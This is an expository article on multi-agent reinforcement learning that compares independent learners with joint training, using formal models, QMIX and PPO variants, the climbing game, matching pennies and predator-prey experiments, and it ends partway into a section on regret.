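# Independent Learning versus Joint Training in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning

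## What independent learning and joint training are

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. It learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, and a good policy collects a lot of reward over time. A discount factor γ, usually a little under 1, makes later rewards count for less. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several agents in the same environment, such as robots in one warehouse, cars on one road or the units of one army in a video game.

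Independent learning and joint training differ in how much information about the other agents is available to each agent during training. In independent learning, each agent runs a single-agent algorithm on its own observations and rewards and treats the other agents as part of the environment. Joint training includes any method that uses information or values about the group as a whole. At the extreme, a single controller picks every agent's action.

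Two families of algorithm dominate the field, and both come in independent and joint versions. Q-learning estimates a value Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect after taking action a in state s and acting well from then on, and the agent takes the action with the highest value. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, making an action more likely when it turned out better than expected. A second network, the critic, usually estimates the expected outcome, and the gap between the actual and expected outcomes is called the advantage. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the most common policy-gradient method in multi-agent work, also limits how much the policy can change in one update.

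### The setting in formal terms

A Markov game, or stochastic game, is the standard model when every agent can see the whole state. All agents act at once, their combined choice (the joint action) determines the next state, and each agent receives a reward of its own:

$$\langle I, S, \{A_i\}, T, \{R_i\}, \gamma \rangle$$

Here I is the set of agents, S the states, A_i the actions open to agent i, T the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, and R_i agent i's reward function. If all the R_i are identical, the game is cooperative. If they sum to zero, the game is zero-sum, and one side's gain is the other's loss. All other games are mixed-motive, meaning the agents' interests partly overlap, as with two drivers who both want to avoid a crash and both want to go first.

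Cooperative research mostly uses a different model, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), which has one reward for the whole team and hides the state:

$$\langle I, S, \{A_i\}, T, R, \{O_i\}, O, \gamma \rangle$$

Each agent receives only a local observation from its own set O_i, with probabilities given by the function O. One observation may leave out relevant information from earlier steps, so in general an agent's policy depends on its whole history h_i of actions and observations. Amato (2026) points out in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that policies that use only the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than policies that use the full history.

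### From separate learners to one controller

Several approaches lie between full independence and full joint control. They differ in what information they use during training and what an agent needs after training.

| Scheme | What training uses | What an agent uses when it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Separate learners (IQL, IPPO with separate networks) | The agent's own observations, actions and rewards | Its own history |
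| Parameter sharing | The experience of all agents, pooled to update one network | Its own history, often with an agent identifier |
| Centralised critic (MAPPO) | Local information for each policy; the full state or all observations for the critic | Its own history |
| Value factorisation (VDN, QMIX) | One value per agent, combined into a team value; QMIX also uses the state | Its own history |
| One controller (central Q-learning) | All observations and the joint action | Everybody's observations |

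The three middle rows are all forms of centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE), in which agents use group information to learn but not to act. Amato notes that nobody has formally defined the term, and interprets it broadly to include any information or coordination that agents have only during learning.

The last row has an exception. If every agent sees the full state, each can run its own copy of the central policy, compute the whole joint action and carry out its own part without communicating with a controller. The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) describes this decomposition and explains that it fails under partial observation, because the copies would need inputs that the individual agents don't have.

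### Two Q-tables

Independent Q-learning (IQL) and central Q-learning are easiest to compare when the state is visible to all. Agent i, learning alone, updates

$$Q_i(s,a_i) \leftarrow Q_i(s,a_i) + \alpha\,[\,r_i + \gamma \max_{a_i'} Q_i(s',a_i') - Q_i(s,a_i)\,]$$

and the central learner updates

$$Q(s,\mathbf{a}) \leftarrow Q(s,\mathbf{a}) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{\mathbf{a}'} Q(s',\mathbf{a}') - Q(s,\mathbf{a})\,]$$

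where α is the learning rate, s′ the next state and bold **a** the joint action. The bracket is the same in both: what the agent just got, plus what it now expects, minus what it expected before. Only the index of the table differs, and a good deal follows from that.

In an example from Albrecht and colleagues, agent 1 plays rock twice in rock-paper-scissors. Its opponent plays scissors the first time and paper the second, so agent 1 receives +1 and then −1. An independent learner uses both results to update its single entry for rock, which drifts towards 0. A joint table has separate entries for rock against scissors and rock against paper, and both values are correct. The independent learner's entry is a correct average over what the opponent happened to do, but it goes out of date when the opponent changes.

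Each added agent multiplies the number of columns in the joint table. The table also needs a single reward, which suits a team with a shared reward but is awkward elsewhere. In a zero-sum game, for example, the two opponents' rewards always add up to zero, so the controller has nothing to learn from their sum. Full central control is therefore limited almost entirely to cooperative problems, whereas independent learners can run unchanged in any kind of game.

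### Moving targets and shared rewards

The standard objection to independent learning is non-stationarity. From agent i's side, the chance of reaching state s′ after action a_i is

$$T_i(s' \mid s,a_i) \propto \sum_{\mathbf{a}_{-i}} T(s' \mid s,\langle a_i,\mathbf{a}_{-i}\rangle) \prod_{j\neq i}\pi_j(a_j \mid s)$$

where the subscript −i means everyone except i. The true transition function T never changes. The policies π_j of the other agents sit inside the formula, though, and they change as those agents learn.

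Suppose a door opens only if two robots push it together. If the partner pushes one time in ten, pushing works one time in ten, and a single-agent algorithm can cope with that by treating the door as unreliable. If the partner then learns to push nine times in ten, the same action in the same state becomes worth far more, and the first robot's estimates are out of date. The partner has the same problem as the first robot learns. The usual guarantee that Q-learning converges assumes a fixed environment, so it doesn't apply here. *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) separately lists a related difficulty, which is that an independent learner cannot always tell chance in the environment from a partner's exploration. A failed push might mean a faulty door or a partner trying something at random.

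A joint-action table avoids this drift because it conditions on the actions all agents took. A centralised critic only reduces it, because the critic estimates the value of the agents' current policies, which keep changing.

The other recurring problem is credit assignment, which means working out how much each agent contributed to a team reward. Albrecht and colleagues illustrate it with level-based foraging, a grid game in which agents can pick up an item only if their combined skill levels match the item's level. In their example, three agents try to collect items at the same moment. Two of them lift an item together, but the third is too weak to lift the one beside it. All three receive +1, so the third agent's learning rule strengthens an action that contributed nothing. Larger teams make this worse because most of an individual learner's reward then comes from other agents' actions,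 as *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017) observes.

One old remedy, difference rewards, pays each agent the team's reward minus what the team would have earned without it. That requires knowing what would have happened, or at least a sensible "do nothing" action to compare against, and many environments have none. COMA, a 2018 method, takes the comparison from a learned critic instead:

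$$A_i(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) = Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i' \mid h_i)\,Q(\mathbf{h},a_i',\mathbf{a}_{-i})$$

The second term averages over agent i's possible actions while holding the other agents' actions fixed. Subtracting it leaves the part of the value due to agent i's choice.

### How QMIX keeps individual and joint choices in step

Value factorisation looks for a middle way: learn a value for the team, but build it out of one value per agent, so that each agent can later act alone. Value-decomposition networks (VDN) do this by plain addition, and QMIX allows any combination that never decreases when one agent's value increases. In the notation of *Weighted QMIX* (2020), a later extension, the two are

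$$\text{VDN: } Q_{tot}(s,\mathbf{u}) = \sum_a Q_a(s,u_a) \qquad \text{QMIX: } Q_{tot}(s,\mathbf{u}) = f_s\big(Q_1(s,u_1),\dots,Q_n(s,u_n)\big),\quad \frac{\partial f_s}{\partial Q_a} \ge 0$$

with u_a for the action of agent a. Both learn by shrinking the squared gap between Q_tot and the target y = r + γ max Q_tot(s′, **u**′), in which a periodically refreshed copy of the network supplies the second term.

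Because of the condition on the derivative, the agents reach a best joint action when each picks its own best action. If the other agents' actions are fixed, f_s never falls when the remaining agent's value rises, so that agent's own best action also gives the highest team value available to it. The same holds for each agent in turn. Suppose agent 1 values left at 2 and right at 5, and agent 2 values left at 1 and right at 3. Under VDN, (right, right) has the highest team value, 8. Under a QMIX mixer that doubles the first value and halves the second, (right, right) still has the highest team value, 11.5. This agreement between separate and joint maximisation is called the Individual-Global-Max property. It also reduces computation, because finding the best joint action in the target takes n separate searches instead of one search over all combinations.

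In practice f_s is a small neural network, the mixing network, with non-negative weights. Passing the state through it directly would wrongly force the team's value to rise with every feature of the state, so separate networks read the state and output the mixer's weights, as *QMIX* (2018) explains. This lets the mixture change freely from one state to another. The derivative of f_s also scales the error signal that reaches each agent's network, which makes it a learned form of credit assignment. After training, the mixer is no longer needed, and each agent keeps only its own value network. Amato calls the per-agent values utilities. They are used only to rank an agent's actions and to add up, or mix, to the right total, not to forecast anything.

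A monotonic mixer cannot represent some team value functions. Suppose two agents each choose between two actions, and earn 1 if they choose the same one and 0 if they differ. Agent 1's better action depends on what agent 2 does at the same time, but a monotonic mixer has to rank agent 1's actions the same way whatever agent 2 does, so no setting of its weights reproduces these payoffs. This does not mean the method will fail in a given task, because an inaccurate value function can still rank the right action highest. Later methods can represent more value functions. QPLEX, from 2021, can in principle represent every value function with the Individual-Global-Max property.

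### Two versions of PPO

Independent PPO (IPPO) and multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) are closer relatives than IQL and central Q-learning. Both give each agent a policy that reads local information, and both improve it with the same clipped objective:

$$L_i = \min\big(\rho_i A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

Here ρ_i is the probability of the action taken under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and A is the advantage. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues set ε to 0.2, so the objective does not increase further once a round of updates has made a good action 20 per cent more likely or a bad one 20 per cent less likely.

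The two methods part ways over the advantage. Both add up discounted one-step errors, $A_t = \sum_l (\gamma\lambda)^l \delta_{t+l}$, where λ sets how far ahead the sum effectively looks, but they compute the errors from different critics:

$$\text{IPPO: } \delta_t^i = r_t + \gamma V(o^i_{t+1}) - V(o^i_t) \qquad \text{MAPPO: } \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

IPPO compares an outcome with what its critic predicts from agent i's own observation, while MAPPO's critic makes that prediction from the full state. Neither method uses the critic during execution, so trained IPPO and MAPPO teams run in the same way.

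If a central critic receives the same input s for every agent, it also gives every agent the same advantage, so by itself it does nothing for credit assignment. Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, gave their critic a mix of global and agent-specific information on the StarCraft tasks that serve as the field's main benchmark. Amato objects to critics that see only the state because they can be biased. In a well-known test problem, two agents must work out which of two doors hides a tiger, and they can listen before opening one. Listening changes what the agents know but not the state, so a critic that sees only the state cannot account for the value of listening. Giving the critic the agents' histories along with the state removes the bias.

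### How independent is "independent"?

Researchers usually run IPPO with parameter sharing, which means that all agents use one policy network and one critic network, both trained on every agent's experience. Sharing speeds up learning when the agents have the same kinds of observations and actions. The agents can still behave differently because they observe different things. Designers often add an agent identifier to the input so that even agents with identical observations can act differently. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the longer QMIX paper, includes identifiers for this reason whenever agents share weights.

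Researchers disagree about whether agents that share network parameters during training are independent learners. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues acknowledge that IPPO "exploits centralised training solely through sharing network parameters", but call it independent because each value estimate uses only local observations. They do not consider MAPPO independent, because it has a central value function. Amato classifies IPPO with shared parameters as CTDE, since agents learning on their own in the real world could not share a network. Albrecht and colleagues' definition, under which each agent learns only from its own observations, actions and rewards, would also exclude it. This stricter reading is the oldest. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (1993), the paper that set up the comparison, Ming Tan simulated hunters chasing prey on a grid and classified hunters that updated a common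 policy as cooperative.

Even learners with separate networks tend to run the same algorithm and update at the same time on data from the same episodes. The existing convergence guarantees for independent policy-gradient methods depend on this implicit coordination.

So calling an algorithm independent or joint gives a reader little information. It is more useful to know what its value function takes as input and which agents' experience changes its weights. A good result for IPPO with shared parameters is evidence that the team did not need a central value function, but much weaker evidence that the agents could have learned without any contact with each other.

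Tan asked whether, for a given number of learners, "cooperative agents outperform independent agents who do not communicate during learning", and then asked, "What is the price for such cooperation?" Tan's agents cooperated by sharing sensations, episodes of experience, or learned policies. Later methods added central critics and mixing networks, and the first question has become in which tasks independent learning matches joint training and in which it falls behind.

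Tan did not study diversity, which now matters as much as the questions Tan's paper addressed. A shared network pulls team-mates towards the same behaviour, while separate networks let their behaviour diverge, which is sometimes useful. This kind of diversity is distinct from variety in one agent's own actions and from variety within a whole pool of partners or opponents. Computation has also become a bigger concern as teams have grown. Tan had already noticed the problem with two hunters on a small grid, because the state space can grow exponentially with the number of partners an agent has to sense.

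## Evidence from small games and grid worlds

In a game with one state and three actions per agent, there is no hidden state, one round has no effect on the next, and a small table can hold every value exactly. If independent learners still settle on a poor outcome, neither partial observation nor a badly fitted neural network can be the reason.

### The climbing game

The standard example comes from *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998). Two agents, A and B, each choose one of three actions simultaneously, and both receive the same payoff for that pair of actions. They play many rounds and start without knowing any of the payoffs.

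| | a0 | a1 | a2 | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **b0** | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.33 |
| **b1** | −30 | 7 | 6 | −5.67 |
| **b2** | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.67 |
| **A's average** | −6.33 | −7.67 | 3.67 | |

The best outcome is (a0, b0), with a reward of 11. It is an equilibrium, meaning that neither agent gains by changing its action alone. The outcome (a1, b1) is also an equilibrium, but its reward is only 7. The averages at the edges of the table are each action's expected reward against a partner that picks at random. For b0, the average is (11 − 30 + 0) / 3 = −6.33.

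Early in training both agents explore, so each faces a nearly random partner. An independent learner's value for an action averages over the partner's choices, so A initially prefers a2 and B prefers b2, which together give a reward of 5. While A keeps choosing a2, B learns that b1 gives 6. Once B has switched to b1, A learns that a1 gives 7. From (a1, b1), any change by one agent alone lowers the reward to 6, 0 or −30, so both stay there. Claus and Boutilier observed this sequence in their runs.

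Neither agent has a reason to switch first, so getting from 7 to 11 would require both to switch in the same round. The better outcome is also hard to reach from the start. If A divides its other choices evenly between a1 and a2, b0 earns B more on average than b2 only when A plays a0 more than about 61 per cent of the time. Likewise, if B divides its other choices evenly between b1 and b2, a0 earns A more on average than a2 only when B plays b0 more than about 65 per cent of the time.

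This failure is called relative overgeneralisation. Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, define it as a preference for a worse equilibrium over the best one because the worse equilibrium's actions do better against arbitrary partners. Their example contains no penalties. The payoff rows are (10, 0, 0), (0, 5, 6) and (0, 6, 7), so the three actions average 3.33, 3.67 and 4.33, and agents that rank actions by average move towards the payoff of 7 and away from the 10. Wei and Luke note that the problem needs at least three actions per agent, which may be why researchers using very small test problems rarely encountered it.

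A second game from Claus and Boutilier shows that penalties make coordination harder. Two of its outcomes give a reward of 10, a safe one gives 2, and players who aim for different good outcomes receive a penalty k. Against a random partner, an action that can lead to 10 averages (10 + k) / 3 and the safe action averages 2/3, so the safe action looks better whenever k is below −8. Claus and Boutilier measured the chance of reaching one of the good outcomes over 100 trials at each penalty, and it fell as the penalty grew. With k at −100, they considered convergence to the safe outcome virtually certain.

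The success rate of independent Q-learning in a small game depends partly on how the agents explore. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, tuned the schedule for reducing exploration, and plain independent Q-learning then found a good outcome in 97 per cent of 500 trials of a game with a penalty of −100. In the climbing game, it succeeded in 16 per cent of trials with the best schedule they found. They also report that changing a single parameter of the schedule could turn a successful experiment into a failure.

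### Why a joint table hardly helped

Claus and Boutilier compared independent learners with joint-action learners. A joint-action learner sees what its partner did and keeps a joint table of values. To choose, it also needs a guess about what the partner will do next, and it takes that guess from how often the partner has chosen each action so far:

$$EV(a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} Q(a_i, a_{-i})\,\Pr(a_{-i})$$

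Suppose B has learned the climbing game's payoffs perfectly and A has so far chosen each of its actions equally often. B's estimate for b0 is then (11 − 30 + 0) / 3 = −6.33, the same value an independent learner would have reached. B's table contains the 11, but its choice rule averages that payoff with the other two.

In a simple game where two agents earn 10 for matching actions and 0 otherwise, Claus and Boutilier found that joint-action learners were slightly more likely than independent learners to be coordinating after a given number of rounds, averaged over 100 trials of 50 rounds. They attribute this advantage to the joint-action learners' more widely spread value estimates, which made them favour the better action a little more strongly. But joint-action learners could also be slow to adapt, because a belief based on many past rounds takes many contrary observations to change. In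 the climbing game, this made agent A slow to follow when agent B changed its action. Beliefs based only on recent rounds worked better in early trials.

Claus and Boutilier argue that in repeated games with a shared payoff, both independent and joint-action learners almost surely converge to an equilibrium, as long as exploration decreases in the right way. Their argument doesn't guarantee that they reach the best equilibrium.

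In these games, the knowledge in a joint table helped little until the agents' rule for choosing actions used it. Claus and Boutilier had each agent score an action by the best payoff it could lead to, weighted by how likely the partner was to play the matching action. In the penalty game with k at −10, joint-action learners using this score reached a good outcome every time, whereas ordinary exploration sometimes ended at the safe payoff of 2. Agents that scored actions by the best payoff alone did poorly because the game has two good outcomes, and they kept aiming at different ones.

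### Optimistic, hysteretic and lenient learners

Other researchers kept the learners independent but changed how each one averages its payoffs. They reasoned that a bad payoff early in training usually results from the partner's exploration, so an agent should discount it.

Optimistic learning, which Lauer and Riedmiller introduced in 2000 as distributed Q-learning, ignores bad news altogether. A value can only rise:

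$$Q_i(s,a_i) \leftarrow \max\big(Q_i(s,a_i),\; r + \gamma \max_{a_i'} Q_i(s',a_i')\big)$$

In the climbing game, B's values become 11, 7 and 5 once the agents have tried every pair of actions, and A's become 11, 7 and 6. Both agents then pick the action that leads to 11. An agent also keeps its current choice until another action is strictly better, which stops two agents from switching between equally good outcomes. Matignon and colleagues mention a proof that the method finds optimal policies in cooperative games without randomness.

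Optimistic learning can fail when rewards are random. Kapetanakis and Kudenko proposed a variant of the climbing game in which (a1, b1) gives a reward of 14 or 0 with equal probability, instead of always 7. The average reward is still 7, but an optimistic B now records 14 for b1 and 11 for b0, and both agents settle on (a1, b1) instead of the better (a0, b0). An optimistic learner cannot tell whether a high reward came from luck or from its partner's choice of a matching action.

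Hysteretic Q-learning is a compromise with two learning rates:

$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a_i'} Q_i(s',a_i') - Q_i(s,a_i), \qquad Q_i(s,a_i) \leftarrow Q_i(s,a_i) + \begin{cases}\alpha\,\delta & \text{if } \delta \ge 0\\ \beta\,\delta & \text{if } \delta < 0\end{cases}$$

with β smaller than α, so that values rise quickly and fall slowly. Take α = 0.1, β = 0.01 and a partner that picks at random. B's value for b0 settles where the expected rises and falls cancel, at 0.1 × (11 − Q) = 0.01 × (Q + 30) + 0.01 × Q, which gives about 6.7. The same calculation gives 4.8 for b1 and 4.2 for b2. The best action now ranks first, even though its true average is the lowest of the three.

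The slower rate does not remove the bias towards lucky draws. With these rates, an action that pays 14 or 0 at random against a settled partner ends up with an estimate of about 12.7, above both its expected value of 7 and the 11 available elsewhere. Raising β lowers the estimate but also gives the −30 payoffs more weight.

Lenient learning reduces an agent's optimism over time. Each action has its own temperature, which drops every time the agent chooses it. While an action is hot, the agent ignores most bad results from it, and as the action cools, the agent moves towards plain averaging. In the variant with the random 14, lenient agents first go to (a1, b1), and their estimate of its value then sinks towards 7 as those actions cool. They recover if both return to a0 and b0 while a0 and b0 are still hot enough for the agents to ignore an occasional −30. If the temperatures fall too early,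 the agents start averaging before they have found the 11. If they fall too late, the agents keep overvaluing actions that gave lucky draws.

Matignon and colleagues ran several of these methods on the same games and counted how often the agents' final choice was the best joint action.

| Learner | Penalty game, k = −100 | Climbing game | Climbing game, one random payoff | Climbing game, all payoffs random |
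|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain independent Q-learning | 97% | 16% | not tested | not tested |
| Optimistic | 100% | 100% | 7% | not tested |
| Hysteretic | 100% | 100% | 82% | 0% |
| Recursive FMQ | 100% | 100% | 100% | 58% |

Recursive FMQ, the strongest method here, records how often an action's highest payoff occurs. The more often it occurs, the closer the action's estimated value is to that payoff rather than to the average. The method works only in games with a single state. The researchers left out lenient learners because they found them too hard to tune. Wei and Luke later built a lenient method for games with many states that usually has at most one parameter to tune. It was in the top group of their comparisons more often than any other method.

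A joint-action learner would avoid the difficulty in the last two columns, because its cell for (a1, b1) averages the 14s and 0s to 7 and the −30s go into other cells. Independent learners can therefore make up for the missing joint table when the game is predictable, but this is much harder when chance in the payoffs looks like a partner's mistake.

### Two gradient learners in matching pennies

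Independent learning can also fail between opponents because their strategies may never converge. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins 1 if the coins agree and loses 1 if they differ, and the opponent's payoff is the reverse. If the matcher shows heads with probability p and the opponent with probability q, the matcher's expected payoff is (2p − 1)(2q − 1). The only equilibrium is p = q = 0.5, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

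Suppose each player treats the other as fixed and moves its own probability a little in the direction that raises its own payoff. With a step size of 0.05, the two rules are

$$p \leftarrow p + 0.05\,(4q-2), \qquad q \leftarrow q - 0.05\,(4p-2)$$

with both updates made at once. Start with a matcher who favours heads and an even-handed opponent:

| Step | p (matcher) | q (opponent) | Distance from equilibrium |
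|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.500 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.460 | 0.204 |
| 2 | 0.692 | 0.420 | 0.208 |
| 8 | 0.498 | 0.266 | 0.234 |
| 16 | 0.226 | 0.505 | 0.274 |
| 24 | 0.508 | 0.820 | 0.320 |
| 32 | 0.874 | 0.487 | 0.375 |

The matcher shows heads too often, so the opponent shifts to tails. The matcher then shifts to tails too, and overshoots. The opponent swings back to heads and the matcher follows. By step 32 they have completed a full cycle and are further from equilibrium than when they began. By step 48 the matcher has stopped showing heads entirely, even though each move by either player was an improvement against the other's strategy at the time.

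Smaller steps slow the outward drift but don't remove the cycle. In the limit of infinitely small steps, which Albrecht and colleagues treat as infinitesimal gradient ascent, the players circle the equilibrium forever at a constant distance. Over a full circle, each player shows heads half the time, so their average behaviour matches the equilibrium even though their behaviour at any given moment does not. The convergence theorems for zero-sum games mostly get round the cycle by changing this learning rule or by averaging play over time.

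Win or Learn Fast (WoLF) is a well-known alteration that keeps the learners independent. A player takes large learning steps when its current policy is doing worse than its past average and small steps when it is doing better. The version that Matignon and colleagues tested had earlier converged in several competitive games. In their cooperative tests, it never found the best outcome in either the climbing game or the penalty game with k at −100, because its rule does not account for the penalties that a partner's exploration causes.

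Joint information also solves matching pennies. Minimax-Q, a 1994 method that Wei and Luke describe, stores a value for each pair of actions and plays the mixed strategy with the best worst-case expected payoff. If the matcher plays heads with probability p, its worst case is −|2p − 1|, which is highest at p = 0.5. A learner that applies this rule to a correct table does not need to keep adjusting to its opponent.

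### Tan's hunters

In environments with several states, agents can share more than their actions. In Tan's 1993 hunting experiments, the prey moved at random, and each hunter was a Q-learner that could see prey only within a limited distance. Tan counted the steps to a capture, and independent learners easily beat hunters that moved at random. Tan then tried having the hunters share sensations, episodes and policies.

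Tan tested shared sensations by adding a scout, an agent that moved at random, could not capture anything, and reported what it saw. The hunter with a scout needed fewer steps to capture prey, both during and after training, and the gain grew with the scout's range of sight. When two hunters scouted for each other at the shortest range, they did worse in training than independent learners. A short-sighted hunter could not stay near a prey long enough for its partner to learn to catch up, so the extra reports mostly interfered with learning. At longer ranges, mutual scouting did better than independent learning. Sharing required a message at every step and gave the hunters more situations to learn about.

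Sharing knowledge bought speed and nothing else. Hunters that updated one common policy, averaged their separate policies now and then, or passed on the full record of a successful hunt for the partner to replay all learned faster than independent hunters. All of them ended at the same level. The costs differed:

- A common policy needs one agent to hold it, with the others sending in sensations and rewards at every step.
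- Averaging costs more as the policy table grows and as the exchanges become more frequent, and it suits only hunters of the same kind.
- Episodes can pass between different kinds of hunter, and episodes from an expert helped novices most of all.

In Tan's last experiments, capturing a prey required two hunters. Independent hunters learned to head straight for a prey, which worked only when both happened to chase the same one. They were penalized when they chased different ones, so their performance fluctuated without improving. A hunter could not tell a nearby partner from a distant one, so Tan added the partner's position to what each hunter sensed. These hunters started more slowly, because they had many more situations to learn, but then overtook the independent ones and stayed ahead. Hunters that also shared what they saw started even more slowly and finished best. Even with only one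 prey to chase, hunters that could sense each other caught it faster.

Tan's result is weaker support for joint training than it may seem. The hunters in the two-hunter task sensed their partners while acting as well as while learning, so the gain may come from better information during the hunt. A method that shares information only in training doesn't give its agents that information when they act.

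A later study, Berenji and Vengerov's *Cooperation and Coordination Between Fuzzy Reinforcement Learning Agents*, reversed one of Tan's findings by changing whether agents that shared a policy were also in the same world. The agents moved around a 20 × 20 grid and learned which short-lived opportunities were worth pursuing. Agents that shared one policy but were each in a separate copy of the world beat independent agents that had trained for several times as long. Agents that shared a policy within the same world did much worse than independent ones. Sharing helped again with two parallel worlds, where each agent shared with its counterpart in the other world instead of with its neighbours. Berenji and Vengerov concluded that sharing made neighbours too alike. They did not measure how alike the agents were, but the parallel-world result makes it unlikely that sharing itself was the problem.

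### Predators and prey in 2026

*Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (Atif, Atif and colleagues, 2026) returns to the kind of task Tan used more than thirty years earlier, with tighter controls. Two predators chase two prey on a grid with a few obstacles. Each agent can move in four directions or stay put, and an episode ends after two captures or 200 steps. A predator earns 100 for a capture and loses 5 at every step, and a captured prey loses 100. An extra reward guides predators towards prey and prey away from predators. The experiments cover six settings, which combine three speed conditions (equal, faster predators or faster prey) with unlimited or limited stamina.

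The experiments compared independent Q-learning (IQL) with central Q-learning (CQL). Each IQL agent learned from its own reward, while each CQL team kept one table over its 25 joint actions and learned from the sum of its members' rewards. Predators and prey could each use either method, which gave four pairings in every setting. Each pairing ran for 200,000 episodes with 10 random seeds, on both a 5×5 grid with about 280,000 possible states and an 8×8 grid with about 11.3 million.

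Each CQL agent in the study averaged the joint table over all its partner's possible actions and took the action with the best average, rather than acting on the best joint action. This is Claus and Boutilier's choice rule with a fixed belief that the partner acts at random. The study therefore added a variant, joint execution, in which both predators carry out the best joint action in the table. This variant provides the comparison that was needed after the 1998 result.

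The researchers wrote down twelve predictions and the rules for judging them before measuring any coordination between trained agents. They counted two predators as coordinating if they captured more prey together than each would with a random partner, and if they either caught prey together or flanked prey more often than random predators did.

Central learning was worse in both roles. CQL predators took up to 18.2 steps longer to make their captures than IQL predators, and predators caught CQL prey up to 24.4 steps sooner than IQL prey. The differences were statistically significant in 22 of 24 comparisons on the small grid and in all 24 on the large one. An extra variant, IQL trained on the summed team reward, separates the effect of sharing the reward from that of using a joint table. On the small grid at equal speed, when both teams used the same method, the shared reward lengthened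 episodes by 3.3 steps and the joint table added another 4.3. Training for five times as many episodes roughly doubled CQL's disadvantage, though with only three seeds. Removing the guiding reward shrank the disadvantage to at most 1.4 steps, so that design choice accounts for part of it.

Several predictions failed. The main one, that predators would coordinate little, failed narrowly on the small grid, where IQL predators facing CQL prey met the definition of coordination in two settings. The effect vanished when the agents stopped making occasional random moves, and no combination met the definition on the large grid. In 20 of 24 combinations of pairing and setting, predators caught prey together more often than random predators did, usually by approaching from the same side, but the pair outperformed its individual members in only two. CQL predators caught prey together less often than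 IQL predators in all 12 comparisons. The researchers had also expected slower predators to cooperate more, because *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning*, by Tsutsui et al., found that the difficulty of hunting alone pushed simulated predators to work together. Instead, predators caught prey together least when the prey were faster.

Joint execution produced the one clear gain for central learning. With faster prey and unlimited stamina on the small grid, it cut capture time from 40.8 steps to 23.7, or 42 per cent, in all 10 seeds. The pair also outperformed its individual members and flanked more, although it did not catch prey together more often than random predators did. In the other small-grid settings, joint execution helped little or made results worse. On the large grid, its predators took 6 to 15 per cent longer to catch prey than ordinary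 CQL predators in every setting and every seed.

Coverage, meaning how much of the table the agents had tried in training, is the likely reason. These are the ranges for the predators over the six settings:

| | 5×5 grid | 8×8 grid |
|---|---|---|
| States visited | 92–99% | 40–58% |
| IQL: own actions tried | 67–83% | 34–43% |
| CQL: joint actions tried | 18–27% | 7–9% |
| IQL: top-rated action never tried | 2–7% of visits | 51–82% of visits |
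| CQL: top-rated action never tried | 7–27% of visits | 87–94% of visits |

The last two rows look odd at first, but the initial values in the agents' tables explain them. Every value starts at zero, and most steps give a reward of −5. With the study's learning rate of 0.25, and leaving the guiding reward aside, one ordinary step lowers an action's value from 0 to about −1.25, so any untried action looks better. In a state that an agent has seen twice, at least three of its five actions are untried, compared with at least 23 of 25 in a joint table. On the large grid, choosing the joint action with the highest value therefore mostly meant trying a new one.

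Because of the same gaps in coverage, the large-grid result depended on how the program broke ties between untried actions, which all have a value of zero. In the usual implementation, IQL takes the first action in the list, a move to the right, and CQL picks at random. With those defaults and both teams using the same method, IQL had shorter capture times in five of six settings. When both methods broke ties at random, CQL had shorter times in five of six. At equal speed, the difference went from 5.5 steps in IQL's favour to 5.6 in CQL's. On the small grid, the tie-breaking rule changed capture times by at most two steps.

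Even the corrected version of that comparison doesn't show that CQL predators hunt better. When both teams use the same method, a short capture time can mean good predators or poor prey, and on the large grid the weakness of CQL prey outweighed the weakness of CQL predators in five of six settings. Only matches between different methods separate these two explanations. The agents on the large grid had also passed an ordinary sanity check by beating opponents that moved at random. Atif and colleagues recommend combining that check with a measure of coverage and using the same tie rules for every method.

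The main limit of the study is its task. One predator can capture a prey alone, so a team that never learns to cooperate can still do well, and central learning's larger table brought little benefit. The researchers built a version that needs two predators for a capture but did not run it. Tan's two-hunter task suggests that the result could differ there. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning in a 2 Versus 2 Free-Kick Task* (Catacora Ocana, Riccio and colleagues, 2019), a small robot football study, suggests the same. Two simulated humanoid attackers take a free kick against a goalkeeper and a defender who blocks the direct shot. In 60 per cent of training runs, a single controller for both attackers found a strategy that always scored. Independent learners sharing one network did so in 20 per cent of runs, though they converged slightly faster on average. The independent attackers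 also had a different reward, based on each one's own approach to the ball, so joint control may not account for the whole gap.

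## What has been proved about independent learners

The failures in the climbing game and matching pennies are results about particular games and learning rules. Theorems about independent learners cover whole classes of games, but each one depends on its assumptions about the game and what the players can observe, and on its definition of success. Many measure success by regret.

### Regret and coarse correlated equilibrium

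A player's regret is the extra payoff it would have earned by using the best single strategy in hindsight, with everyone else's play unchanged. Over T rounds it is

$$\mathrm{Reg}_{i,T} = \max_{\sigma_i} \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[V_i(\sigma_i,\sigma_{-i}^{(t)}) - V_i(\sigma^{(t)})\big]$$

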